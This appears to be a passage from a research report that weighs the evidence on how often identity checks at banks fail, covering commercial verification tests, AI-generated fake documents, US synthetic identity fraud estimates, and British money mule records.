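A check with several steps can reject many honest people even if each step looks reasonable. If document, face and liveness tests independently reject 10%, 1% and 5% of honest applicants, about 85% pass all three (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95).

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports on a test of five complete commercial checks by the US General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies. The 3,991 participants used their own phones in their own surroundings. Four of the checks rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of honest users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One check wrongly rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. The study left out people who gave up partway, so the true rates may be higher.

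The agency's researchers included known fraudulent applications in the study so that vendors could not approve everyone, but left those applications out of the published results. The study therefore gives good figures on how the checks affected honest applicants, but no false acceptance rate.

DHS combined the results of its first programme to estimate how whole checks would perform. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the 3,024 possible combinations of document, face and liveness software met the targets for both security and ease of use, and that the median combination passed 46% of genuine users. SAIC's scientists work on the DHS tests, and the company promotes independent testing as a service, so it has an interest in the matter. The 46% is the median across all possible combinations, including those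 with products that hardly worked. A bank would be unlikely to buy most of these combinations, so the General Services Administration's figures are a better guide to what customers experience.

Banks' own records can't easily supply the missing data on false acceptance. Vemury told Nextgov that even the companies selling these checks don't always know how well they work, and often rely on customers to tell them how much fraud gets through. When a check rejects someone, people tend to assume it caught a fraudster. Other applicants give up partway through, and the bank can't tell whether they were criminals or just frustrated.

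### Generated documents and faces

Generative AI has made convincing fakes cheaper to produce. On 13 November 2024, FinCEN alerted financial institutions that suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes (realistic pictures, video or audio made with AI) had increased since 2023. The reports often involved altered or invented identity documents. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-generated, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

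FinCEN's alert draws on reports from banks, so it is good evidence that generated documents sometimes pass. It gives no rate, because it covers only the cases that banks suspected. Banks often found the fakes by rechecking the documents from account opening, in some cases after suspicious activity on the account. This suggests that the first check had failed and later monitoring caught the fakes. FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks, but warns that criminals may be able to generate responses to these too.

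Researchers have had trouble building reliable detectors. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) designed imaginary ID cards, printed them, photographed them with three devices, and then used generative tools to make digitally altered versions. Four leading forgery detectors struggled with these images. The detectors were research algorithms, and commercial products may do better or worse.

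Published results for faces look stronger. The best method in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* had a mean error of 3.74%, averaging false acceptance and false rejection, on datasets it had not trained on. The four public datasets date from 2012 to 2017, so the figure is weak evidence about faces made with current tools. European standards now also require independent tests against false images that reach the software without passing through the camera. The DHS and NIST liveness figures do not cover this kind of attack.

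*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of document forgery and detection, reports that AI-generated documents have passed automated KYC checks. Prosecutors have obtained a guilty plea over the sale of such documents. The paper also cites a Forrester and Experian survey in which 69% of organisations in India considered their KYC systems inadequate against generated documents. Experian sells identity checks, and the survey measured firms' opinions of their systems, so the figure should not be used as a failure rate.

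### Fraudulent accounts per 100,000 applications

To estimate how many fraudulent accounts it will open, a bank needs to know how many fraudsters apply as well as the check's false acceptance rate. If N people apply, a fraction f of them use fraudulent documents and the check accepts a fraction a of those, the number of fraudulent accounts is N × f × a. The table applies this formula to two document systems from the 2025 rally, Microblink's and the one that rejected the fewest genuine documents. The values of f are invented for illustration.

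| Per 100,000 applications | Microblink (accepts 0.88% of fakes, rejects 3.15% of genuine documents) | Most lenient system (accepts 13.8%, rejects 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fraudulent: fraudulent accounts opened | 9 | 138 |
| 1% fraudulent: honest applicants rejected | 3,119 | 594 |
| 5% fraudulent: fraudulent accounts opened | 44 | 690 |
| 5% fraudulent: honest applicants rejected | 2,993 | 570 |

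If 1% of applications are fraudulent, the stricter system turns away about 20 extra honest people for each extra fraudster it stops. About three quarters of the people it rejects are honest, so a count of rejections is a poor measure of how much fraud a bank has prevented. If 5% are fraudulent, the number falls to fewer than four honest people for each extra fraudster. A bank with few fraudulent applicants, or one that loses little on each fraudulent account, could reasonably choose the lenient system for commercial reasons unrelated to the harm someone else might do with the account.

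The calculation assumes that criminals' fakes are about as good as the laboratory's and that each fraudster applies once. Better fakes or repeated attempts would raise the number of accounts, while later steps such as the face match and a credit bureau search would lower it. The calculation also takes the applicants as given, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's simulated check tests whether an AI system could be an applicant.

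These checks do little to stop people who sell their accounts. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 applicants with fraudulent documents, another 1,000 of the 100,000 are real people who plan to sell their accounts. Microblink's system would reject 3.15% of these sellers, the same rate as for anyone else with a genuine document. It would admit about 970 of them, compared with nine of the applicants with fraudulent documents. A system that made no errors would admit all 1,000 sellers.

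## Estimates of synthetic identities in US credit and bank records

US government testers could count the errors of document and face checks because they knew which samples were fake. Lenders have to infer whether a customer exists from an application and perhaps some years of payments. Several companies have estimated how many synthetic identities get through, mostly in the United States, and most of these companies sell products that detect them.

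### How an invented person acquires a credit record

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), the first of its three papers on the subject, attributes much of the problem to the Social Security number. The government created the number in 1936 to track earnings and benefits, but it generally stays the same for life, and businesses and other agencies came to use it as a general identifier. Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers are static, so anyone who learns them can repeat them, and data breaches exposed more than 446 million records of personal details in 2018 alone. A fraudster can combine a real number with an invented name, slightly alter a real person's details, or make everything up.

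The fraudster then applies for credit under the new name. The lender checks with a credit bureau, a company that records people's borrowing, and typically refuses because the bureau has no file on the applicant. But the lender's enquiry creates a file, which the law requires the bureau to open whether or not anyone has confirmed the identity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020). Later lenders can mistake this file for evidence that the person exists. The refusal therefore makes the next application easier, whereas a refusal by a bank that shares a fraud register would make it harder.

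Eventually a lender, sometimes one that specialises in risky borrowers, approves a small credit line. The fraudster spends a little and repays on time for months or years while the credit score and limits rise. Some fraudsters shorten the wait by having the identity added as an authorised user on an account with a good record. Finally the fraudster "busts out", borrowing up to the limit and disappearing.

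In 2013 federal prosecutors charged 18 people over a synthetic identity scheme that spanned 28 states and eight countries. The ring had built more than 7,000 identities and used them to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. It stole over $200 million, and some in the industry thought the true figure was close to $1 billion. Lenders approved synthetic identities thousands of times, but the success rate can't be calculated from the Federal Reserve's account, which omits the number of applications they refused.

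### Fraud without a complaint

When a thief uses a real person's name and credit, that person usually notices strange charges and complains. Only the fraudster receives a synthetic identity's bills. Some synthetic identities use a Social Security number that the government never issued, so the number has no owner to report the misuse. If the number is real, it often belongs to a child, an elderly person or a homeless person, who is unlikely to check a credit record. A child may discover the misuse only at 18, when applying for a first loan.

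Lenders therefore tend to discover a synthetic identity only after a default. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) cites an estimate by TransUnion, a credit bureau, that lenders write off fewer than 30% of the accounts it considers likely to be synthetic. The paper concludes that the rest are temporarily behaving like normal customers. Some may instead be real customers whom TransUnion has wrongly flagged.

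Even a default may not reveal the fraud. Collections staff can't find the debtor, further investigation costs money, and the lender often records an ordinary credit loss. TransUnion points out that the lender's fraud team then never learns what happened, and that the lender trains its credit models on mislabeled data.

Estimates based on unpaid loans also leave out synthetic identities used only to hold and move money, a use that matters for AI agents. Someone who opens an account for this purpose has no need to borrow, so the account could stay open for years without appearing in any lender's losses.

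### The $6 billion estimate

The most widely quoted figure, from the consulting firm Auriemma, is that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. Frank on Fraud's 2017 blog post *Synthetic Identity Fraud Losses Are $6 Billion Annually* gives some details that later citations omit. Auriemma attributed 5% of charged-off accounts (those that lenders had written off) and "up to 20%" of credit losses to synthetic identities, with an average loss of $15,000. The total excluded store cards and car loans, so the full cost would be higher.

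The main text of the Federal Reserve's first paper gives Auriemma's estimate that synthetic identity fraud accounted for "up to" 20% of credit losses in 2016, but the summary graphic omits "up to". The Federal Reserve's two later papers also omit those words, and so present an upper bound as a central estimate.

The figures are at least consistent with each other. Losses of $6 billion at $15,000 per account imply about 400,000 charged-off synthetic accounts. If these made up 5% of all charged-off accounts and 20% of losses, the other 7.6 million lost lenders about $3,200 each, and a synthetic identity would cost nearly five times as much as an ordinary defaulter. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated from data on smaller lenders that the ratio was 4.6 and that synthetic identities caused slightly more than 20% of losses.

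This agreement would be more reassuring if both companies had confirmed that the borrowers did not exist. Ira Goldman, who led Auriemma's work on the subject, said it was "extremely difficult" to tell synthetic identities from customers in financial hardship because they had so much in common. He was confident only that many accounts in collections had synthetic characteristics. If analysts treat a large unpaid balance and a missing borrower as signs of a synthetic identity, they will naturally find that synthetic identities cause large losses.

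Auriemma also suspected that synthetic identities contributed to a 14.8% rise in late credit card payments in the year to early 2017. But American Banker's *Synthetic account fraud a likely culprit in issuers’ rising charge-off rates* notes that increased consumer borrowing may explain most of it. In 2018, a year after its own estimate began to circulate, Auriemma described data gathering as "a critical first step" towards estimating the cost of synthetic identity fraud.

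Terry, in *What is Synthetic Identity Theft and How Can You Spot it?*, reports that Experian put the average loss at $6,000 per account. Equifax (2026) gives an average of about $13,000 per known synthetic identity. These figures may not conflict, since one identity can hold several accounts, but they should not be used interchangeably.

### The 85% to 95% that older models missed

ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, estimated that traditional fraud models had failed to flag 85% to 95% of the applicants it identified as synthetic. This range measures how often those models disagreed with ID Analytics' own model, so it is not a false acceptance rate.

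ID Analytics estimated how often traditional models failed to flag an applicant as high-risk when its own model had flagged that applicant as synthetic. The traditional models' true miss rate is how often they fail to flag applicants who are actually synthetic, and measuring it requires an independent record of which applicants were real.

Suppose the vendor's model flags 1,000 applicants and the traditional models flag 100 of them, so the two disagree about 90%. If all 1,000 are synthetic, the traditional models missed 90%. If 800 are real people with unusual records, such as recent immigrants, and the traditional models flagged 100 of the 200 synthetic applicants, they missed half. In either case, the share missed would be higher if there were other synthetic applicants whom neither kind of model flagged.

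The share of synthetic applicants who get an account is also a different figure, because a lender can refuse an applicant its fraud model did not flag. Suppose all 1,000 applicants are synthetic and the traditional models miss 900, but lenders refuse 700 of those 900 for lack of a credit history. Then 200 of the 1,000, or 20%, get an account. The ID Analytics figure does not count refusals, so it cannot be used as the probability p that an attempt with a false identity succeeds.

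The comparison also put the traditional models at a disadvantage, because their designers built them to catch thieves who impersonate real people and must spend quickly before the victim notices. A synthetic identity may behave like a good customer for years. Newer tools may do better. One credit union told the Federal Reserve that its machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests, but the paper does not explain how the credit union knew which ones were synthetic.

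McKinsey's *Fighting back against synthetic identity fraud* scored people's profiles by how much data existed about them and how well it matched across sources, and treated low scores as a sign of a synthetic identity. 85% of profiles scored well and another 10% fell just outside the normal range. The other 5% looked suspicious, but the scoring did not check them against a list of people known to be real or invented. The Federal Reserve papers repeated McKinsey's claim that synthetic identity fraud was the fastest-growing financial crime in the United States, although the second and third added "reportedly".

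### From a share of accounts to a success rate

Estimates of the share of new accounts that are synthetic come closer to measuring how often checks fail. SentiLink, another fraud-detection company, reported finding synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts, and thought the share could be as high as 2.7% at some institutions. Its data came from smaller institutions, which may not be typical.

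To turn such a share into a success rate, one also needs to know who applied. If a fraction f of applicants are synthetic, and lenders accept a fraction a of those and a fraction h of everyone else, the synthetic share of new accounts is

s = fa / (fa + (1 − f)h).

Suppose 0.5% of the accounts lenders open belong to synthetic identities, and lenders accept 60% of real applicants. If 1% of applicants are synthetic, lenders must be accepting about 30% of them. If 5% are synthetic, lenders are accepting only about 6%. The same share of synthetic accounts could therefore result from fairly weak checks and few fraudsters, or from much stronger checks and many fraudsters. Repeated applications complicate this further, because an identity that fails at one lender and succeeds at the next counts as one refusal and one account, even though the fraudster still got an account.

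### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest estimates come mainly from credit bureaus, which have data on millions of accounts and sell tools for finding synthetic identities. TransUnion rated 0.19% of bank card, store card, car and personal loans as having a high risk of being synthetic, according to Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data*. TransUnion says 14.4% of the people its model flags turn out to be real. If that applies to these accounts, the share falls to about 0.16%, before adding any synthetic identities the model missed.

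Biometric Update also reports that around 80% of financial services customers whose debts lenders had written off received a high synthetic risk score, despite passing a standard identity check. This figure is 16 times Auriemma's share, and it is hard to believe for defaulters in general because it would mean that most of them are synthetic identities. Either the figure covers a narrower group, or the score also flags many real people who have fallen into debt.

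The dollar estimates are even harder to compare. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives figures from the research firm Datos Insights and from Mitek, which sells identity checks. TransUnion's two totals appear in Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) and Help Net Security's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* gives the largest range, which it attributes to unnamed industry sources.

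| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Auriemma, 2016 | $6 billion | Lenders' losses, excluding store cards and car loans |
| Datos Insights and Mitek, 2020 | $1.8 billion | Losses on unsecured credit |
| Datos Insights and Mitek, 2025 | $2.94 billion | Losses on unsecured credit |
| TransUnion, 2024 | $3.3 billion | Potential losses in the credit categories it measured |
| TransUnion, June 2026 | $2.4 billion | Potential losses, including $1.5 billion on car loans |
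| Unnamed industry sources | $20–40 billion | Annual losses |

The companies in the first two rows probably counted different things. Otherwise, their figures would mean that losses fell by 70% in four years while the industry was warning of rapid growth. TransUnion's figures are for exposure, or what lenders could lose if the suspected accounts defaulted. Yet the annual losses reported by unnamed sources are at least six times TransUnion's largest exposure estimate. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) cautions that its estimates cover only the types of credit it measured, so the true exposure may be larger.

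Companies that sell detection have an interest in large numbers. TransUnion launched new synthetic identity scores in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*), and Equifax published its $13,000 average in an announcement of a similar product. Their figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot inspect the models behind them. A 2018 estimate of synthetic identity fraud in US credit cards by Aite Group, a research firm, has a similar conflict of interest, because it was based on interviews with 33 executives, some of whom worked for fraud-detection vendors.

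Losses can also rise while checks improve. TransUnion's *Auto Loan Fraud Losses More Than Triple in Key Categories* (2026) reports that synthetic fraud losses on car loans grew from $93 million in the third quarter of 2018 to $208 million in the third quarter of 2025, even though incidents declined across many types of fraud. Fraudsters had moved to larger loans, and cars had become more expensive. Banking Exchange's *Synthetic identities still pose significant risk* describes an earlier ID Analytics study, which found that there were fewer synthetic identities among applicants but that the rate of fraud among those that remained had more than doubled since 2010.

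Some of the bureaus' scores predict missed payments. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) looked at car loans to borrowers with the best credit ratings. Of the accounts with a high synthetic risk score, 7.9% were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 0.3% of the low-risk ones. This is good evidence that the score helps lenders avoid losses. But 92% of the high-risk accounts were not that far behind, and payment records cannot show how many of those belonged to real people and how many to fraudsters who were waiting to default.

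### What banks report to the government

FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity*, published in January 2024, analyzed the reports of suspicious activity that financial firms filed in 2021. It found that about 1.6 million of the 3.8 million reports, or 42%, related to identity, and that these described $212 billion in suspicious activity.

Analysts judged 135 of 247 checkboxes on the reporting form relevant, and picked out 2,326 relevant terms from nearly 16,000 different free-text entries. They then sorted the reports into 14 types of activity and read some of the narratives to confirm the types. A report that belongs to several types is counted once in each, so the counts by type add up to 2.4 million reports and $351 billion. FinCEN's breakdowns, such as the 69% of reports that involved impersonation, use this larger total.

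FinCEN defines identity-related activity very broadly. Half of the 2.4 million are "general fraud", which includes altered cheques and misused card numbers. A forged signature on a cheque is weak evidence about whether the bank knows its own customer.

Firms filed only about 3,000 reports with FinCEN under synthetic identity, describing $182 million, compared with about 222,000 for identity theft and 154,000 for third-party money laundering, which includes money mules. If Auriemma was right that lenders charged off 400,000 synthetic accounts in 2016, and the number stayed similar, banks reported fewer than 1% of such accounts as synthetic. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several accounts, and some cases may appear under "false records" or general fraud. The low percentage fits the Federal Reserve's finding that lenders often book these cases as bad debt, but it could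 also mean that Auriemma's estimate was much too high.

The small number also does not show that synthetic identities are rarer than money mules. A mule's account often receives unusual payments that monitoring software can detect, while a carefully run synthetic account looks normal until it defaults.

A suspicious activity report shows that a firm suspected something, but the suspicion may have been wrong, and the identity check may have worked, since some reports describe applications that the firm refused. The dollar amounts can include attempted payments, repeated reports of the same activity, and the same money counted both entering and leaving an account. Like FinCEN's alert on deepfakes, the analysis gives no failure rate, because its 42% is a share of reports, not of applications or accounts.

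### Checking the number with the agency that issued it

The most direct defence against an invented name is to ask the Social Security Administration whether the name, birth date and number belong together. The agency has sold this check to subscribers since 2008, but it originally required the number holder's written consent and usually took several days, which was too slow for lenders that approve customers almost instantly. A 2018 law required an electronic version, which the agency began introducing in June 2020. The customer now consents electronically, and the lender learns immediately whether the three details match the agency's records.

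This should catch someone who attaches an invented name to a child's number. It does not test whether the applicant is the person the details describe, so a thief who knows someone's real name, birth date and number would pass. Experts interviewed by the Federal Reserve expected fraudsters to move towards this kind of identity theft. If they do, the success rate will fall less for false identities overall than for synthetic ones.

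The service was also limited by design. Only financial institutions and firms acting for them could use it, which excluded phone companies and medical providers. They could check new applicants but not existing customers, so the service could not detect synthetic identities that already had accounts. The planned system would be offline for periods overnight, and an honest customer could fail the check by applying as Bob when the agency's records list Robert.

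The Federal Reserve's 2020 paper records optimism about the service at its launch, before anyone could measure its uptake or effect. A good test would compare the share of synthetic identities among new accounts before and after lenders joined, and also count identity theft. TransUnion's later data are weaker evidence, but they suggest that the service did not end the problem. In 2025, the company linked synthetic identities to a record number of newly opened accounts, Financial IT reported.

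### Why the problem is mainly American

The Federal Reserve attributes the concentration of synthetic identity fraud in the United States to the country's reliance on static identifiers. Lenders' enquiries add to the problem by creating credit files. Until 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number also showed where the government had issued it, so lenders could roughly check the number against what an applicant told them. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers randomly to protect them and make the supply last longer, and lenders could no longer check new numbers this way.

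LexisNexis, a data company, found some indirect support for this explanation. The number of identities that first appeared in a credit bureau's records rose sharply after 2011, including an 800% rise in 2015, while the number of new US identities from births and immigration stayed roughly constant. Real people can also first appear this way, so the increase suggests synthetic identities but doesn't show how many there are.

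More recent claims suggest the problem is spreading. TransUnion's *Looking Ahead* named synthetic identities the top fraud trend for Britain in 2026. LexisNexis reported an eightfold worldwide increase in 2025, to 11% of all reported fraud, with strong growth in Latin America, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025*. LexisNexis linked the Latin American growth to regulated gambling, where fraudsters have little need to spend years building a credit history, so its figures may measure a different problem from the one American lenders face. An eightfold rise in one year may also partly reflect changes in how its clients classify fraud.

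A national electronic identity should make the American method harder, provided that firms check it properly. A person's record would start with the government rather than with a lender's enquiry, and the applicant would have to use a credential the government had issued to that person. The American estimates are therefore a poor guide to how often invented people get accounts in countries with strong electronic identity, though those countries still have to deal with stolen credentials and rented accounts. A national number alone would offer much less protection, since fraudsters can steal and use it as they do a Social Security number.

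## Bank and fraud-register records of money mule accounts

Money mules are real people, whereas lenders looking for synthetic identities have to guess whether a customer exists. Banks discover mule accounts when a victim complains or when monitoring software flags the payments. They then close the account and sometimes enter the customer on a register that other firms can search. These records cover only mules who were caught, but they give some idea of how criminals use the accounts and how long the accounts had been open, which makes it possible to estimate how many mules a check at account opening could have kept out.

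### How the money moves

Most of the British evidence concerns authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending the money themselves. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, describes a typical case. The fraud starts outside the bank, on social media or over the phone. The victim pays money into an account that a criminal controls, often a mule's. In 96% of cases in 2024, the payment went through Faster Payments, the British system for near-instant transfers of up to £1 million. The money then moves through more accounts, often in smaller amounts, before it is spent by card, withdrawn as cash, converted to cryptocurrency or sent abroad.

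Investigators sort the accounts in a chain by generation. The first-generation mule receives money directly from the victim, the second-generation mule from the first, and so on. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a survey of 35 firms in September 2026 and examined 140 fraud cases with a group of 22 firms. *Firms crack down on money mules but need to do more* reports that criminals usually cash out between the second and fifth accounts.

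The FCA's *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database* (2025) found that most firms investigated alerts about first-generation accounts but were less responsive to alerts about later ones, even when the risk factors were clear. Some acted only on payments above a certain value. This weakens the protection that a longer chain should give banks, since each account is another chance to notice the money. In a hypothetical chain of three firms, each with a 30% chance of stopping the money, it would get through 34% of the time (0.7³). If the first firm had a 30% chance and the next two had 5% each, it would get through 63% of the time.

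*Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, a paper on laundering and digital payments, reports that a growing number of fraud schemes include laundering from the start, using mule networks, nominee accounts and a trade in bank and exchange accounts.

### Eight weeks of payments at Lloyds

The most detailed public record of activity in mule accounts comes from Lloyds Bank, which gave Westmore and Owen anonymised data on £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules between 17 June and 11 August 2024. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts from law enforcement and industry, none of them from Lloyds. Lloyds Banking Group funded the study.

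Nearly 28% of the money that these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left by the end of the first hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. A bank that waits for the victim to complain will therefore often be too late. But about a third of the money left between the first hour and the end of the first day, so a bank that acts within a few hours can still stop some of it from leaving.

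These figures may exaggerate how fast mules usually move money. Monitoring systems check for rapid turnover, so Lloyds was probably more likely to catch an account emptied in ten minutes than one whose holder kept the money for three weeks and spent it slowly.

Faster Payments carried 57% of the money leaving the mule accounts, in 7,631 transfers that averaged £532. Debit cards accounted for 18%, transfers between accounts 11%, cash withdrawals 10% and other methods 4%. Much of the card spending went on food, drink and taxis, which suggests that mules kept some of the money, in effect as pay. But the biggest recipient of card payments by value was an international remittance company, with a crypto exchange third and a foreign exchange business fifth.

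Westmore and Owen found £58,550 of card payments to crypto businesses, less than 1% of the £7.2 million. The actual share could be higher, because money that moved to another bank could have gone into crypto from there.

The FCA's later review found that card payments were the most common way of cashing out. This is consistent with the Lloyds data, because the FCA was describing the end of the chain, while Lloyds could see only the next step after its own customer's account. For a first-generation mule, that step is often a transfer to a second-generation mule. LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules*, which quotes the review, adds that crypto cash-outs were fewer but larger.

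### Accounts that passed their checks years ago

About 60% of the mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old, so most had passed their opening checks long before the summer of 2024. If Lloyds had introduced a test in June 2023 that turned away every applicant who would ever become a mule, it would have prevented at most 40% of these accounts. Even a test in place for five years would have missed about 20%. A real identity check would prevent far fewer mule accounts because it does not test applicants' intentions.

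Westmore and Owen conclude that criminals seem to prefer established accounts to new ones opened for the purpose, at least at traditional banks. The ages of the mule accounts don't support this without the ages of the bank's ordinary accounts, because most accounts at an old bank are old. Accounts less than a year old made up 40% of the mule accounts at Lloyds. If they made up 10% of all Lloyds accounts (an invented figure), a new account would be six times as likely as an older one to belong to a mule.

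Old accounts are harder to police because a few hundred pounds of stolen money may look normal among years of real wages and shopping. The age of an account also doesn't show when its owner became a mule, since someone may have banked honestly for six years before lending out the account last month.

### Where the transfers went

Of the money that left by Faster Payments, 38% went to three digital firms that offer banking and transfers through apps, and 20% went to just one of them. That is about £800,000, or 11% of everything that left the accounts. More than 450 payments went to banking-as-a-service providers, which let other companies offer accounts under their own brands and so sit one step further from the customer. (The study calls this 10% of payments, but 450 is only about 6% of the 7,631 transfers, so the percentage may have a different base.)

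A large traditional bank may benefit from research which finds that stolen money goes to its newer competitors, but the Payment Systems Regulator, which collects fraud data from the industry, found something similar. Westmore and Owen report that firms outside the 14 largest banking groups handled just over 8% of Faster Payments in 2023 and received 53% of the fraudulent ones. On those figures, a payment to one of these firms was about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment to one of the big groups.

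The regulator's data include a small firm only if it is among the top 20 recipients of fraud, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average small firm. It does show that criminals can find a few firms that are much easier to use than the rest, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman found when they emailed company providers. Several of the experts whom Westmore and Owen interviewed blamed weak checks of new customers at firms trying to grow quickly.

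### How many accounts British firms close

The 35 firms in the FCA's survey closed the accounts of 184,935 suspected mules in 2023, 233,269 in 2024 and 238,396 in 2025. About 92% of the closed accounts were personal. In 2025, people aged 25 or under held 85,425 of them, fewer than the 91,073 held by people aged 26 to 39. People in their forties held 37,274, up from 25,760 a year earlier.

Britain has roughly 55 million adults, so the 2025 total is about one closure for every 230 of them. The share of adults who had an account closed is a little lower, since some accounts belonged to businesses and some people may have had accounts closed by more than one firm. The FCA cautions that closures can rise simply because firms have more customers or have got better at spotting mules.

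The number of closures also doesn't show how many mule accounts are in use. If firms close C accounts in a year, a fraction v of which belonged to mules, and catch a fraction d of all mule accounts in use, then the number in use is Cv/d. Suppose 90% of the accounts closed in 2025 belonged to mules. There were then about 430,000 mule accounts if firms caught half of them, and more than two million if they caught a tenth. Nobody has published a reliable value for d, but the FCA found that criminals had used some accounts repeatedly before firms closed them, so firms don't always catch a mule at the first suspicious payment.

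The closures imply, as a rough minimum, that well over 100,000 accounts a year in Britain are used to move criminal money, unless firms are wrong about most of the people they remove. The closures can't be used to calculate q, the chance that an attempt to borrow someone's account succeeds, because they don't show how many people criminals had to ask.

Estimates of the money involved are less reliable. Robertson, in *Money mules as a service*, estimates it at about £10 billion a year. Losses to authorised push payment fraud in Britain were just over £450 million in 2024. Even if all of that money passed through five accounts and was counted at each one, the total would be about £2.3 billion. Either the rest of the £10 billion comes from other crimes, such as card fraud or drug dealing, or the estimate is too high.

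### The Cifas register

Cifas, a non-profit, runs the National Fraud Database, which nearly 800 British banks, insurers, retailers, phone companies and other organisations use to warn each other about fraud. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most ever and 6% more than in 2024. Over 242,000 were identity fraud and over 78,000 were account takeovers, in which a criminal takes control of a real customer's account.

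At least another 106,000 cases were "misuse of facility", 43% more than the year before. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) defines this as misuse of an account or product by its genuine holder. This category is the register's closest count of failures that no identity check would prevent, but many of the people in it are not mules. It also covers people who take credit with no intention of repaying it (Lipson, *ID theft and stolen accounts were big in 2025*).

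Cifas reports over 22,000 cases in a filing category for mules that it introduced in 2025. These must be part of the 106,000 misuse cases, although Cifas's announcement lists them with the words "In addition". If they were separate, identity fraud, takeovers, misuse and mules would add up to 448,000, more than the total for all fraud. About a fifth of the recorded misuse was therefore explicitly filed as muling.

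In the first half of 2026, Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 mule cases, 69% more than in the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of the increase to better detection and to the new category. Other Cifas figures suggest that the category had a large effect. Mules made up 30% of misuse cases, which implies a total of about 43,000, while Professional Security reports more than 51,000 for the first half of 2025. Misuse as a whole therefore fell by about 15% even though mule cases rose. Part of the rise may come from firms relabelling cases that they would previously have filed as another kind of misuse.

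Before 2025, Cifas used a looser definition, counting cases with "intelligence indicating" mule activity. On that basis, the FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023) reports over 39,000 cases in 2022, and Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity* (2023) reports 17,286 in the first half of 2023. Cifas (2025) reported 11% more in the first half of 2024, or about 19,200. Rolfe's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports a 17% fall in the first half of 2025, which gives about 16,000. But if the 13,000 cases of early 2026 were a 69% rise, the first half of 2025 had only about 7,700. The two definitions seem to give totals for the same six months that differ by a factor of two, so joining them into one series would show a large fall in muling that did not happen.

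Counts for 2024, which predate the new category, differ on the direction of the trend. Finextra's *Savings accounts see huge surge in mule-linked activity* gives figures from National SIRA, another register, which pools data from more than 150 organisations.

| Source | What it counts | Change from 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FCA, published September 2026 | 233,269 suspected mules whose accounts 35 firms closed | Up 26% |
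| FCA, earlier figure reported by Rolfe | More than 225,000 people identified as mules | Up 23% |
| National SIRA, reported by Finextra | Reports of accounts used to receive fraudulent or disputed funds | Up 17% |
| Cifas, reported by Robertson | More than 34,000 cases of suspected mule activity | Down 8% |

Firms were removing more suspected mules but reporting fewer of them to Cifas. Rolfe says analysts attributed the later fall in filings to guidance that encouraged firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully, since many young mules are coerced or deceived. Mondaq's *FCA Money Mules Review* (2026) reports that the FCA's September review also highlighted falling filing rates. Account closures are a better guide than filings to the number of mules, although they include people whom the firm only suspected.

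### Why most mules never reach the register

The FCA's 2025 review explains much of the gap. Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 firms removed 194,084 mules and reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database. One firm reported 6%, while some reported more than 66%. Firms of similar size can therefore appear to have very different numbers of mules purely because they report different shares of them.

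The main obstacle is the standard of proof. A firm may close an account because it suspects the customer, but to file a case with Cifas it needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, says this evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". Firms must also speak to the customer to find out whether someone duped them. The strict standard is justified because a Cifas marker can make it hard to open a bank account or get credit. However, it keeps many people who lent their accounts without understanding what they were doing off the register, even though criminals can move stolen money through those accounts just as easily.

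Some firms set a higher bar for filing than the standard required. Their policies excluded cases such as attempted frauds, losses below a set value, customers in certain age groups and mules further down the chain. The FCA reviewed a sample of customers whom firms had removed as mules but not reported, and thought the firm should have filed in nearly a third of these cases. A few firms searched the register but contributed no cases.

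Even a case that reaches the register may not affect the mule's other accounts. Only one of the 13 firms in the FCA's case review kept checking the register in real time after taking on a customer. Most of the others missed new markers that other firms had added, in one instance for more than two years. Most firms do search the register when a new customer applies, but a marker doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. The firms that the FCA reviewed assessed flagged applicants individually.

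Mules often have no register entry, and when they do, it mostly affects accounts they haven't opened yet. A person with accounts at four banks who is caught at one may keep using the other three. The earlier calculation about applying to many banks therefore fits mules less well, because it assumed that a register entry would follow the first refusal and spoil later attempts.

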